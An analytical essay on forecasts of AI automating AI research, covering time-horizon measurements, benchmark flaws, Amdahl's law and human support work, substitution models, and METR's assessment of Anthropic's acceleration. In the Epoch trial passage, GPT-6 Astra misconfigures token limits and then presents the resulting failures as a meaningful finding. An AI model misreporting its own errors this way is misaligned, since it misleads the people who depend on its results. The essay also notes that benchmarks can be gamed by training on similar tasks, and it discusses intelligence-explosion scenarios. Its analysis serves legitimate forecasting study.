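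*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) presents results from a new, harder set of tasks, whose difficulty METR judged partly from estimates and partly from baselines. It reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months in the original study. Public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and on coding and optimization they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

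Results on judgment were weaker. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, describes two of these tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so these failures may not last. For now, the first test suggests that models cannot take over deciding what to test and how, which is one of the main jobs behind the time horizon.

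### Work that happens before the task begins

METR's comparison between people and models is fair, because both generally get the same instructions and tools. But both start after someone has prepared the tasks, so the comparison leaves out the hours spent on preparation. A 27-hour horizon therefore measures how much a model can do alone once that preparation is done.

In an ordinary job, someone has to decide what needs doing, find the relevant files, get permission to use them and judge whether the result is good enough. METR compares its tasks to work for a new hire or a freelance contractor, and warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do eight hours of an experienced professional's job. Most jobs also involve other people and results that software can't score. In follow-up work, METR found that models' performance dropped substantially when it judged their work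 as a whole instead of using an automatic verifier.

Familiarity with a project is a kind of preparation too. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a small set of real issues from METR's own software and found that the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The models' success rates fit the contractors' times but were lower than the maintainers' times would have predicted. If the same ratio held for today's longer tasks, a 27-hour horizon would equal 1.5 to 5.4 hours of work by someone who already knew the project. A model with that horizon would still be useful, but less able to replace a maintainer than a manager might expect from the 27-hour figure.

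Critics have also questioned how well a small set of tasks can represent a whole field. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only six of the original samples were two to four hours long, and that most of these came from cybersecurity contests. Many task descriptions are public, so a developer could train a model on similar contests and lengthen its measured horizon without improving it at most other work. METR has since enlarged its collection, which makes this harder, but adding more contests would do little to test whether a model can work out what a client wants.

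### How human review changed SWE-bench Verified

How solutions are checked can matter as much as the task. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in 2024, contains 500 problems from open-source software projects such as Django. People screened the problems to make sure that the descriptions were clear and that automatic tests could check the solutions.

In March 2026 METR reported that project maintainers who reviewed models' solutions that had passed the tests would have rejected roughly half of them. If that held for a model that passed the tests on 70% of problems, maintainers would accept its work on about 35%. METR cautions that the agents might have done better with more help or human feedback. A few comments from a person might therefore make many of the rejected changes acceptable, but writing those comments is also human labor.

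Other faults probably made scores too low. The later audit that led OpenAI to stop using the benchmark found serious faults that the original human screening had missed in 82 problems, or at least 16% of the full set. Some of these faults could cause correct solutions to fail. Reviewing the problems is a separate job from reviewing the solutions, and a benchmark's users can't tell how far its scores are wrong, or in which direction, until both are done.

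SWE-bench Verified is unlikely to be an isolated case. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in a recent set of reviews Epoch AI graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and could not reach a verdict on four others because too little information about them had been published.

### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI tried to measure autonomy by giving six models 11 tasks from its employees' own work, including graphic design, planning research projects and drafting short articles. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average.

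A score of 65% does not mean that a model saves 65% of the labor. Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or revised every one of these tasks if a person had submitted it, so someone would still have to find and fix the mistakes. The items a model meets may also be the easier ones. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but had more trouble turning them into runnable experiments.

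One failure in Epoch's trial involved the kind of preparation that a benchmark usually supplies. GPT-6 Astra had to run a small pilot experiment on other AI models, and it set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. METR's staff check whether a model had enough tokens before they publish its score, but GPT-6 Astra had to notice the problem itself.

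*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes another trial of six models, held in November. None met Epoch's standard for employees, though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. This is good evidence that, at least at one research organization, a model can lead on benchmarks and still need a person to finish its work.

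However, the trials may make progress look slower than it is. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch removes each task once a model can do it, the remaining tasks will always be ones no model can pass, however much of the staff's work AI has taken over. The trials also include some human preparation, since Epoch's staff chose the tasks and wrote the rubrics.

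### Does preparation change the trend?

Human preparation may take little time compared with the task, and it may matter less as tasks get longer. An hour spent writing instructions doubles the human time for a one-hour task but adds less than 4% to a 27-hour one. Models are also taking over some of the preparation. Coding agents can already install old software projects, write tests and program robots to reset their own workspaces. But longer projects usually take longer to explain and check. If explaining and checking always take a fifth as long as the task, their share of the time will stay the same however long tasks become.

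Even a large gap might not affect the trend. Suppose a model's horizon on unprepared work is G times shorter than its horizon on METR's tasks. If G stays constant, both horizons double equally fast, and the one on unprepared work lags behind by

doubling time × log₂ G.

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a tenfold gap means a lag of about 12 months. A forecaster who ignored the gap would be about a year too early but right about the growth rate. If the gap doubled every year, however, the horizon on unprepared work would double only about every 5.1 months, and the forecast's error would grow over time.

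Kwa and colleagues found some support for a constant gap. They rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the surroundings change during the task or resources are limited. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves of the set. This is only a partial test, because even the messier tasks were scored automatically.

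Errors in the human times also seem to affect the level of the time horizons more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varying the treatment of failed baselines and uncertain times. The doubling time always moved by less than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. The data could not rule out one bias that might change the trend. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, a typical professional would have taken longer on those tasks than the recorded times.

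Human estimates changed the measured trend on SWE-bench Verified. Its annotators estimated how long each problem would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. Using those estimates, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They think the annotators underestimated the easiest problems most, which would have made the weaker models' horizons too short and the later growth too steep. If METR's estimates for very long tasks are too low, they could have the opposite effect and make recent growth look too slow, so the new 3.6-month figure depends partly on how good those estimates are.

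Doubling the human time a task takes may not always make it harder for a model by the same amount, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that it does. Difficulty barely rose between two and 30 minutes of human time but rose steadily outside that range, so the tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 was much easier than the one from 30 minutes to five hours. A doubling of the horizon could therefore reflect a small improvement in one period and a large one in another. This is less of a problem for the latest horizons, which are well above 30 minutes.

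The strongest evidence for a growing gap comes from data on real use. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares models' horizons on work inside OpenAI and Google with the same models' estimated horizons on METR's tasks. At 80% success, the estimated METR horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models available on September 1, Naam estimated a METR horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes. Naam also says the gap grew between June and October.

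The larger ratio is probably an overestimate. Naam's figure of 26.7 hours at 80% success is a projection from scores on other benchmarks, and METR later measured 27 hours at only 50% success. If 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter, METR's tasks would give 4.5 to 6.75 hours, which is 23 to 34 times OpenAI's figure. If the gap stayed at that size, it would mean a lag of 16 to 18 months. Real work also includes impossible requests, an objection that Naam discusses. If more than a fifth of requests were impossible, no model could reach 80% success at any task length. The evidence that the gap is large is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is widening, which relies on a few months of data and on projected horizons.

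A direct test would give models the same jobs in two forms. One would be the request as a colleague first made it, with access to the usual files and people. The other would be a finished specification, with installed software and a verifier. Running several generations of models on both would show whether the gap between the two horizons stays constant. The researchers would have to keep the jobs that models had already mastered and label the ones that nobody could do. They would also have to record how long people spent explaining each job, answering questions, and checking and repairing the result. If that time stayed constant as the jobs got longer, preparation would become a small part of the work. If it grew in proportion, a longer horizon would not by itself reduce the share of work left to people.

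AI companies already have much of the data needed to measure this human work in the records of their employees' sessions with coding agents. METR has analyzed 5,305 such records from its own technical staff to estimate how much time AI saved them. Session records can show when a person stepped in and what they asked for, but not the time they spent deciding what to ask before opening the session.

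## How the remaining human work limits a speed-up

Forecasters use Amdahl's law to calculate how much the remaining human work limits a speed-up in AI research. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the underlying argument in 1967 about programs in which only part of the work can be split across several processors.

Suppose a piece of research takes H hours of human work, one step after another. AI takes over a fraction f of those hours and gets through them s times as fast as people did. The research now takes

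(1 − f)H + fH/s

hours. Dividing H by this gives the speed-up:

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

If AI is so fast that its share takes almost no time, f/s is close to zero and the formula becomes

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f).

Automating half the hours of human work doubles the speed of the research, and automating 90% of them makes it ten times as fast. Each additional percent automated adds more speed than the one before. Going from 98% to 99% doubles the speed, while going from zero to 1% raises it by about 1%.

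This version of the law assumes that every step happens, one after another, and that the automated steps are nearly instant.

### Research hours and support hours

In an invented example, one unit of progress, such as a tested improvement to a model, takes 80 hours of researchers' time and 20 hours of support from people who grade answers, repair environments and restart failed runs. AI then cuts the researchers' time by 90%, to 8 hours. A forecaster who counts only researchers expects research to go ten times as fast. But the 20 hours of support remain, so the total falls from 100 hours to 28, and research goes only about 3.6 times as fast. If AI took over all the support too, only the researchers' 8 hours would remain, and research would go 12.5 times as fast.

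| Researchers' hours automated | Speed-up if support is ignored | Speed-up with manual support | Speed-up with automated support |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 3.6 | 12.5 |
| 99% | 100 | 4.8 | 125 |
| 100% | No limit | 5 | No limit |

Automating support work matters most once AI does most of the research. When AI replaces half of the researchers' hours, automating support as well raises the speed-up only from 1.7 to 2.5. When AI replaces 90% of them, automating support raises it from 3.6 to 12.5, because the 20 support hours, originally a fifth of the human work, are now more than 70% of what is left. If humans keep doing all the support work, the speed-up can never exceed 5, however good AI becomes at research.

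The forecaster's mistake is also hard to notice early. At 50% automation, the forecast speed-up is 2 and the true one is 1.7, a difference that a survey of researchers could easily miss. A method that has been roughly right so far could therefore be wrong by a factor of almost three at 90% automation.

### Hiring, skipping and working ahead

A company with a support bottleneck would try to get around it. The easiest assumption to relax is that work happens strictly in series. If the support work can be easily divided among workers, a company could use ten times as many of them and finish 20 hours of work in two. The table shows this option and others, all starting from the case where AI does 90% of the researchers' hours.

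| Change to the support work | Human hours per unit | Hours from start to finish | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 28 | 3.6 |
| Skip 5 hours that AI doesn't need | 23 | 23 | 4.3 |
| Do 15 hours once for every ten units | 14.5 | 14.5 | 6.9 |
| Do 15 hours in advance | 28 | 13 | 7.7 |
| Use ten times as many workers | 28 | 10 | 10 |

Adding workers or doing the work ahead of time shortens the wait without reducing the labor. An automation fraction calculated from human hours would stay at 72% after either change, even though research would go more than twice as fast. Amdahl's law gives the right speed-up only if it counts just the hours that other work has to wait for.

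Working ahead has a limit, though. Each unit still takes 20 hours of support, but the researcher's time per unit has fallen from 80 hours to 8. One support worker could keep up with four researchers before automation, but now each researcher needs two and a half support workers to keep the stock of finished work from running out. Faster research can therefore increase the demand for support labor, even as AI takes over most of the research.

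Hiring on this scale looks feasible for much of the data work, since suppliers can add hundreds of contractors within weeks. Other jobs are hard to divide among more people. Ten engineers will not find an obscure hardware fault in a tenth of the time, and ten people can't share one of METR's 27-hour baselines. For this reason, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt distinguishes serial from parallel acceleration in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an April 2026 blog post from Redwood Research. A serial acceleration of four means everyone works four times as fast, while a parallel acceleration of four means the company has four times as many people. Greenblatt considers the parallel kind much less useful. He adds that, depending on the definitions, AI doing 90% of the work can be worth far less than staff who work ten times as fast.

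### Delays that labor can't shorten

Some steps take a fixed time however many people or AI systems are available. Suppose each unit in the example also needs a ten-hour robot trial. Without automation, each unit then takes 110 hours. If 90% of the researchers' hours are automated but support stays manual, it takes 38 hours, a speed-up of 2.9 rather than the 3.6 possible without the trial. Automating the support as well raises the speed-up to 6.1 rather than 12.5. Even if AI did all the human work instantly, the ten-hour trial would limit the speed-up to 11. The automation fraction would then be 100%, since a robot's running time isn't human work.

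More robots would help only partly, as with *ENPIRE*, where eight robots made the research about 2.5 times as fast.

Training runs cause a similar delay for language models. A better training method improves a company's best model only after the company has trained a model with that method. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added this delay to the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, which made very fast growth in AI capabilities less likely in its forecasts.

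AI also takes time to do its share of the work. If it does the 72 automated hours of work ten times as fast as people did, that work still takes 7.2 hours, so the speed-up is 2.8 with manual support and 5.8 with automated support. Agents usually finish METR's tasks only several times faster than people do, so this correction is large for now. It should shrink as models get faster, unlike the time the robot trial takes.

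### When one kind of work can replace another

In its strict form, Amdahl's law also leaves no room for trading one kind of work for another. In practice, a team short of human graders could run twice as many experiments and accept rougher scores. Economists describe such trades with a constant-elasticity formula. For two kinds of work, it is

Y = (w₁x₁^ρ + w₂x₂^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here Y is output, x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of the two kinds of work relative to their earlier levels, and the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. The parameter ρ determines how easily one kind of work can replace the other. Suppose both kinds have a weight of one half, and a company does ten times as much of the first but no more of the second.

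| ρ | How the two kinds of work combine | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Either fully replaces the other | 5.5 |
| Close to 0 | Each contributes a fixed percentage gain | 3.2 |
| −2 | Each replaces the other only slightly | 1.41 |
| Minus infinity | The scarcer one sets the limit | 1 |

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will automate coding and then the rest of AI research. The model uses a ρ of −2 for different coding tasks, according to *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which Thomas Kwa wrote as a research note for METR. At that setting in the table, ten times as much of one kind of work raises output by 41%, and a million times as much would hardly raise it further.

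People can also move to the jobs that AI can't do. If AI supplies a practically unlimited amount of the automated work and people spread themselves over the rest, the formula gives

speed-up = (1 − f)^(1/ρ − 1).

As ρ goes to minus infinity, the exponent approaches −1 and the result is Amdahl's law. When ρ is −2, the exponent is −1.5. The speed-up in the example would then be 6.7 with manual support and 44 with automated support, compared with 3.6 and 12.5 under Amdahl's law. Slight substitution therefore makes a big difference near full automation, and it makes automating the support more valuable.

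Those figures hold only if the supply of AI work is almost unlimited. If AI only makes the automated jobs ten times as fast, the speed-ups fall to 3.5 and 6.8. The formula also assumes that people can switch jobs. If AI takes over a programmer's coding, the programmer could restart training runs instead, but might be unable to grade a legal argument and might not want to spend the day resetting robots.

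Kwa (2026) found some evidence on substitution between coding and other work in a researcher's job. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding. If they needed code and other work in fixed proportions, instant coding would free that time and let them do twice as much other work. They would then need only twice as much code, so an eightfold increase would be impossible.

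It would be possible, but strange, with very weak substitution. Economists often use the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead of ρ, and it is one third when ρ is −2. At an elasticity of 0.3, AI would have to make coding about 114 times as fast, and researchers would now spend only 3.5% of their time on it. Kwa found this implausible and concluded that the elasticity is at least 0.5, which means ρ is at least −1. That estimate is for substitution between coding and all other research work, so it doesn't directly contradict the ρ of −2 that the AI Futures Project uses for substitution between different coding tasks.

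Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, as Kwa acknowledges. An earlier METR trial suggested that developers write perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for the same job when they use AI. Correcting for that would still leave about a 4.4-fold increase, down from eightfold. A harder problem is that researchers may be writing code of little value because it has become easy or fun to produce. If so, the extra code is weak evidence of how well it replaces other work.

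Amdahl's law is therefore probably too strict for the work researchers do themselves, since they can run experiments they would once have skipped now that code takes less effort to write. It may be about right for some support work, because extra code doesn't put a dropped mug back on the table or replace a failed GPU unless someone uses it to build a system that does.

### Adding computing power

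Researchers who work faster also need computers to run their experiments. Greenblatt's rough formula for progress in AI algorithms is

progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both labor and research compute doubles the rate of progress. Labor here means serial labor, so the formula can use the speed-ups in the example directly. With research compute fixed, a labor uplift of 3.6 makes algorithmic progress about 2.0 times as fast, and an uplift of 12.5 makes it about 4.0 times as fast. The forecaster who forgot about support and expected an uplift of 10 would predict progress 3.5 times as fast.

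Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and finds values from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible for labor. They make a big difference to the result:

| Exponents for labor and compute | Algorithmic progress with manual support | Algorithmic progress with automated support |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 1.5 times as fast | 2.1 times as fast |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 2.0 times as fast | 4.0 times as fast |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 2.4 times as fast | 5.9 times as fast |

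Models also improve because companies train them with more computing power, which labor does not directly speed up. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs. If training runs keep growing at their old rate, the overall pace of progress is

2/3 × algorithmic speed-up + 1/3.

With the middle exponents, the overall pace is about 1.7 times the original with manual support and 3.0 times with automated support. Doubling the pace would take a labor uplift of about 5.3. In the example, support work starts as a fifth of the human hours. If it stays manual, the uplift can't exceed 5 even if AI does everything that researchers do, which limits the pace to 1.95 times the original.

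A company could compensate for slow human work by buying more computing power, but raising algorithmic progress from 2.0 to 4.0 through computing alone would take about 4.6 times as much research compute. For a company spending the $19 billion projected for OpenAI in 2026, that would cost almost $70 billion more a year at constant prices. Hiring almost any number of graders or technicians would cost less, so a bottleneck that money can remove is unlikely to last long at a large AI company. Fixed delays, a shortage of experts and difficult diagnoses matter more for forecasts because money can't do much about them.

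AI companies are also likely to buy more computing power as AI speeds up their staff. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that faster researchers make each unit of research compute more useful because they have more ideas to test. If a company matched a labor uplift of 3.6 with 3.6 times as much research compute, algorithmic progress would be 3.6 times as fast, compared with 2.0 times without the extra compute. Someone who observed only the final speed might credit AI with the whole increase, including the part that came from added compute.

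Critics doubt that enough labor could produce any rate of progress with a fixed number of computers, as Greenblatt's formula implies. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* quotes an argument from Epoch AI that if labor and computing need each other, AI labor can speed up research only until computing becomes the bottleneck. The passage cites an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labor and capital in American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4.

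Under the constant-elasticity formula, with that ρ and weights of 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for computing, labor uplifts of 3.6 and 12.5 would make algorithmic progress 1.9 and 2.9 times as fast. Unlimited labor would make it only about 7.4 times as fast. According to Kwa's research note, the AI Futures Project's median for ρ between labor and computing is −0.15, which raises the limit to about 200 times with the same weights.

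The choice of formula therefore hardly affects the case with manual support, but it reduces the benefit of automating the support. Greenblatt favors a formula close to the one with fixed exponents, at least for increases of less than 30 times. There is little direct evidence. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two versions of the constant-elasticity formula to data from four AI companies for 2014 to 2024. Labor and computing could replace each other fairly easily in one version, but not in the version that accounted for the growing size of the leading models.

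### Kwa's model of automated AI research

The calculations so far treat the automation fraction as given. A forecast also has to predict how it rises as AI improves. Kwa's research note does this with eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Its main equation is

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β).

| Symbol | Meaning | Kwa's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| S | How efficiently software turns computing power into AI capability | Growing fivefold a year in January 2026 |
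| S′ | How fast S is increasing | Follows from the rest |
| L | Human research labor | Doubles each year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| f | The automation fraction | 25% to 50% in January 2026 |
| α | How much extra labor helps | About 0.10 to 0.35 |
| C | Computing power | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly |
| ζ | How much extra computing power helps | About 0.52 to 0.88 |
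| β | How quickly further improvements become harder | 0.3 to 1 |

The first term contains Amdahl's law. People do only the work that AI can't, so if AI does half the work (f = 50%), a staff of 100 accomplishes as much as 200 people did before. Kwa also assumes that AI never delays people and, to be conservative, that extra AI work can't make up for missing human work.

The exponent α is smaller than Greenblatt's 0.55 mainly because L/(1 − f) represents additional workers rather than faster ones. Automating the support in the example would raise research output by 13% to 55% with Kwa's range, but would double it under Greenblatt's formula. Kwa's range fits a company whose support staff work alongside many projects at once, while Greenblatt's formula fits better if each project stops until its support work is finished.

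The last term describes how improvements get harder to find. Dividing the equation by S gives the growth rate of S, which is research output divided by S^β. Each time software efficiency doubles, research output has to rise by 23% to 100%, depending on β, to keep the growth rate the same.

A second equation links the automation fraction to AI capability:

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v).

Effective compute, C × S, combines computing power with software quality. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the research work, and v determines how quickly automation rises beyond that. Raising automation from 50% to 73% requires effective compute to grow by a factor of between 4.5 and 67. The two equations form a loop because better software raises f, which speeds up research and improves the software further.

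Leaving out support work could bias f in more than one way. In the 80/20 example, suppose AI does half of the researchers' hours and none of the support. A forecaster who counts only researchers would set f at 50% instead of the correct 40%. At the growth rates Kwa assumes for early 2026, effective compute rises 13-fold a year, and f takes three to eight months to rise from 40% to 50%. If AI then automates support as easily as research, the wrong starting value only makes the forecast a few months too early.

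The error could also be in the opposite direction. AI already does much of the grading that people once did. If AI did 75% of the support hours and 50% of the researchers' hours, the correct f would be 55%, and the forecast would be slightly too late.

Kwa's second equation may also get the shape of the curve wrong, which would be a more serious error. It lets f approach 100% as effective compute grows, because it assumes that each gain in capability automates a constant fraction of the work people still do. But a better language model may not help much with replacing a hard drive or clearing a jammed robot. If AI never took over the 20 support hours, f would stop at 80%, and AI research would never reach 99% automation. Models could still improve a great deal, because computing power and better software keep contributing to progress in Kwa's equation. The date of 99% automation would then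 be a poor guide to when very capable AI will arrive.

Kwa's suggested ways of measuring f might miss this problem. They include studying records of coding-agent sessions, running trials with and without AI, and asking AI companies' employees about their uplift. All of these collect data on people who use AI in technical work. The estimate would include a contractor's grading only if employees counted the time they spend waiting for it.

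The December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model assumed that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, guessed that modeling data separately would lengthen the forecast a little, at least where AI-generated data is hard to rely on.

In Kwa's simulations, the median date for 99% automation is 2032. Two assumptions delay that date the most: that the difficulty of improving software rises faster, and that each gain in capability automates less work. Support work that is hard to automate would have much the same effect as the second assumption. Kwa found that dates after 2036 generally required both assumptions, but the simulations didn't include tasks that AI can never take over.

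Kwa advised against putting much weight on the exact date. The forecast is now ten months old and predates METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives shorter forecasts, based largely on that assessment.

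## What forecasts assume and what has been measured

On November 10, 2026, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast to an earlier date. Lifland and colleagues now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the team member who expects the fastest progress, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The team calls METR's assessment the biggest reason for the change.

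### Whose work the forecasts count

A company reaches the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone when it would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. Because this choice concerns only researchers, a company could reach the milestone while thousands of contractors still wrote rubrics for it and technicians still replaced its failed GPUs. The date of the milestone therefore isn't the date when people leave the training pipeline.

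Lifland and colleagues also forecast a broader milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which would beat the best human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. They put its chance of arriving before 2028 at 35% to 65%. The milestone would include the work of the lawyers and bankers who write training tasks, but not that of the people who reset robots or swap hard drives.

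The December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model included data work only through the assumption that data improves as fast as algorithms. For the November update, the team put more weight on several simpler methods. The last column of the table is an inference from how each method works.

| Method | Predicted Superhuman AI Researcher | Where human support work could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in research taste, the skill of choosing what to try | July or September 2027 | Past delays are already in the trend |
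| Extend the labor uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 | Only if staff notice that they are waiting |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on automated tasks | Late 2027 | Only if the tasks include it |
| Extend the growth in uplift per benchmark point | July or December 2027 | Past delays are already in the trend |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of a software feedback loop | Sometime in 2027 | Assumed not to stop the loop |
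| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 | Data assumed to keep pace |

An extrapolation can account for contractors without mentioning them. If waiting for human data slowed Anthropic last year, the measured trend is already lower because of it. The extrapolation goes wrong if the delay matters more as AI takes over the rest of the work, as Amdahl's law predicts for any job that stays manual. The agreement among the forecast dates is also weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods use data from the same company.

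The February 2027 date needs particular caution. The team ran its model with many combinations of assumptions and kept the runs in which AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. Even the version with Kokotajlo's assumptions had given that outcome less than a 4% chance, so the runs the team kept are unusual and may match the observation for the wrong reasons. When the team also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

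### A feedback loop in software alone

Davidson's model belongs to a line of work on what would happen if AI did all the research on AI software while the stock of computers stayed the same. Better software would let the same computers run more or better AI researchers, who would improve the software again. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined this loop in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The crux is a number usually written r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. In the simplest version of the loop, each doubling of software takes

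2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes about 21% less time than the last and progress accelerates. If r is 0.7, each takes about 35% longer and the loop fades.

This result depends on research effort growing along with the software. If every round of improvement instead needs something people supply at a fixed rate, such as newly written tasks that the latest model can't solve, effort stays constant and each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as long as the one before. With the same r of 1.5, each doubling takes 59% longer than the last instead of 21% less time. A single human input that can't expand would therefore be enough to turn an accelerating loop into a slowing one, provided that nothing could replace it and the research had to wait for it.

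According to Lifland and colleagues, Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year if the software loop takes off. The model does not estimate how likely the loop is to take off.

This loop hardly depends on robot labor. The experiments run on computers that already exist, and resetting a software environment takes almost no human work. People still have to keep the data center running, but they don't have to put a mug back on a table between experiments. A language model could therefore become much better at designing language models even if robots remained as dependent on people as they are today.

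Forecasts about AI's effect on the physical world are different. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) proposes judging the speed of AI's impact by progress in fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry and spacecraft. Cotra asks readers to imagine that AI can do all the intellectual work in those fields by 2028, and to estimate how many years of progress at the old human pace would then happen in each calendar year.

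The answer depends heavily on how much of the time is spent on physical work. For example, a hypothetical materials project takes 100 days, 40 of which go to preparing samples, running tests and repairing equipment, and none of this work can overlap with the thinking. If AI did the other 60 days' work instantly, the field would make at most 2.5 years of progress per year. Robots that cut the physical work to 10 days would raise the limit to 10 years of progress per year. Whether they could do that depends on how many trials a robot completes in a day, which depends on how often it jams, who frees it, and how long people take to prepare each new task.

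Software progress could also come to depend on physical work, because once a company has exhausted what its existing chips can do, further progress requires factories, power plants and construction crews. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarizes a discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil of Mechanize. Kokotajlo sees a chance of over 50%, and Erdil about 20%, that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, although he expects AI to control robots in simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed by next year. His two forecasts are compatible because robots that can do simple jobs would still leave a great deal of physical work to people.

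### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), is the most direct measurement so far of how much AI speeds up an AI company. Between August 12 and October 29, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. One team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during this period, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

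METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate rests on AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, AECI has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

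When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says one could argue from the public models alone that there was one jump, when Claude Mythos appeared, and otherwise no change in pace. The unreleased internal models make that argument hard to sustain. METR saw their scores and the dates when staff got access to them, but it did not ask to try the models itself, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

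METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, but some researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon.

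Readers can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says that a majority of the evidence it found most informative was redacted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside readers therefore have a published benchmark trend, which is open to dispute, and METR's judgment that the redacted evidence supports the same conclusion.

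Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. In a document published in August, the company said that AI had sped up its research significantly, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in that version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

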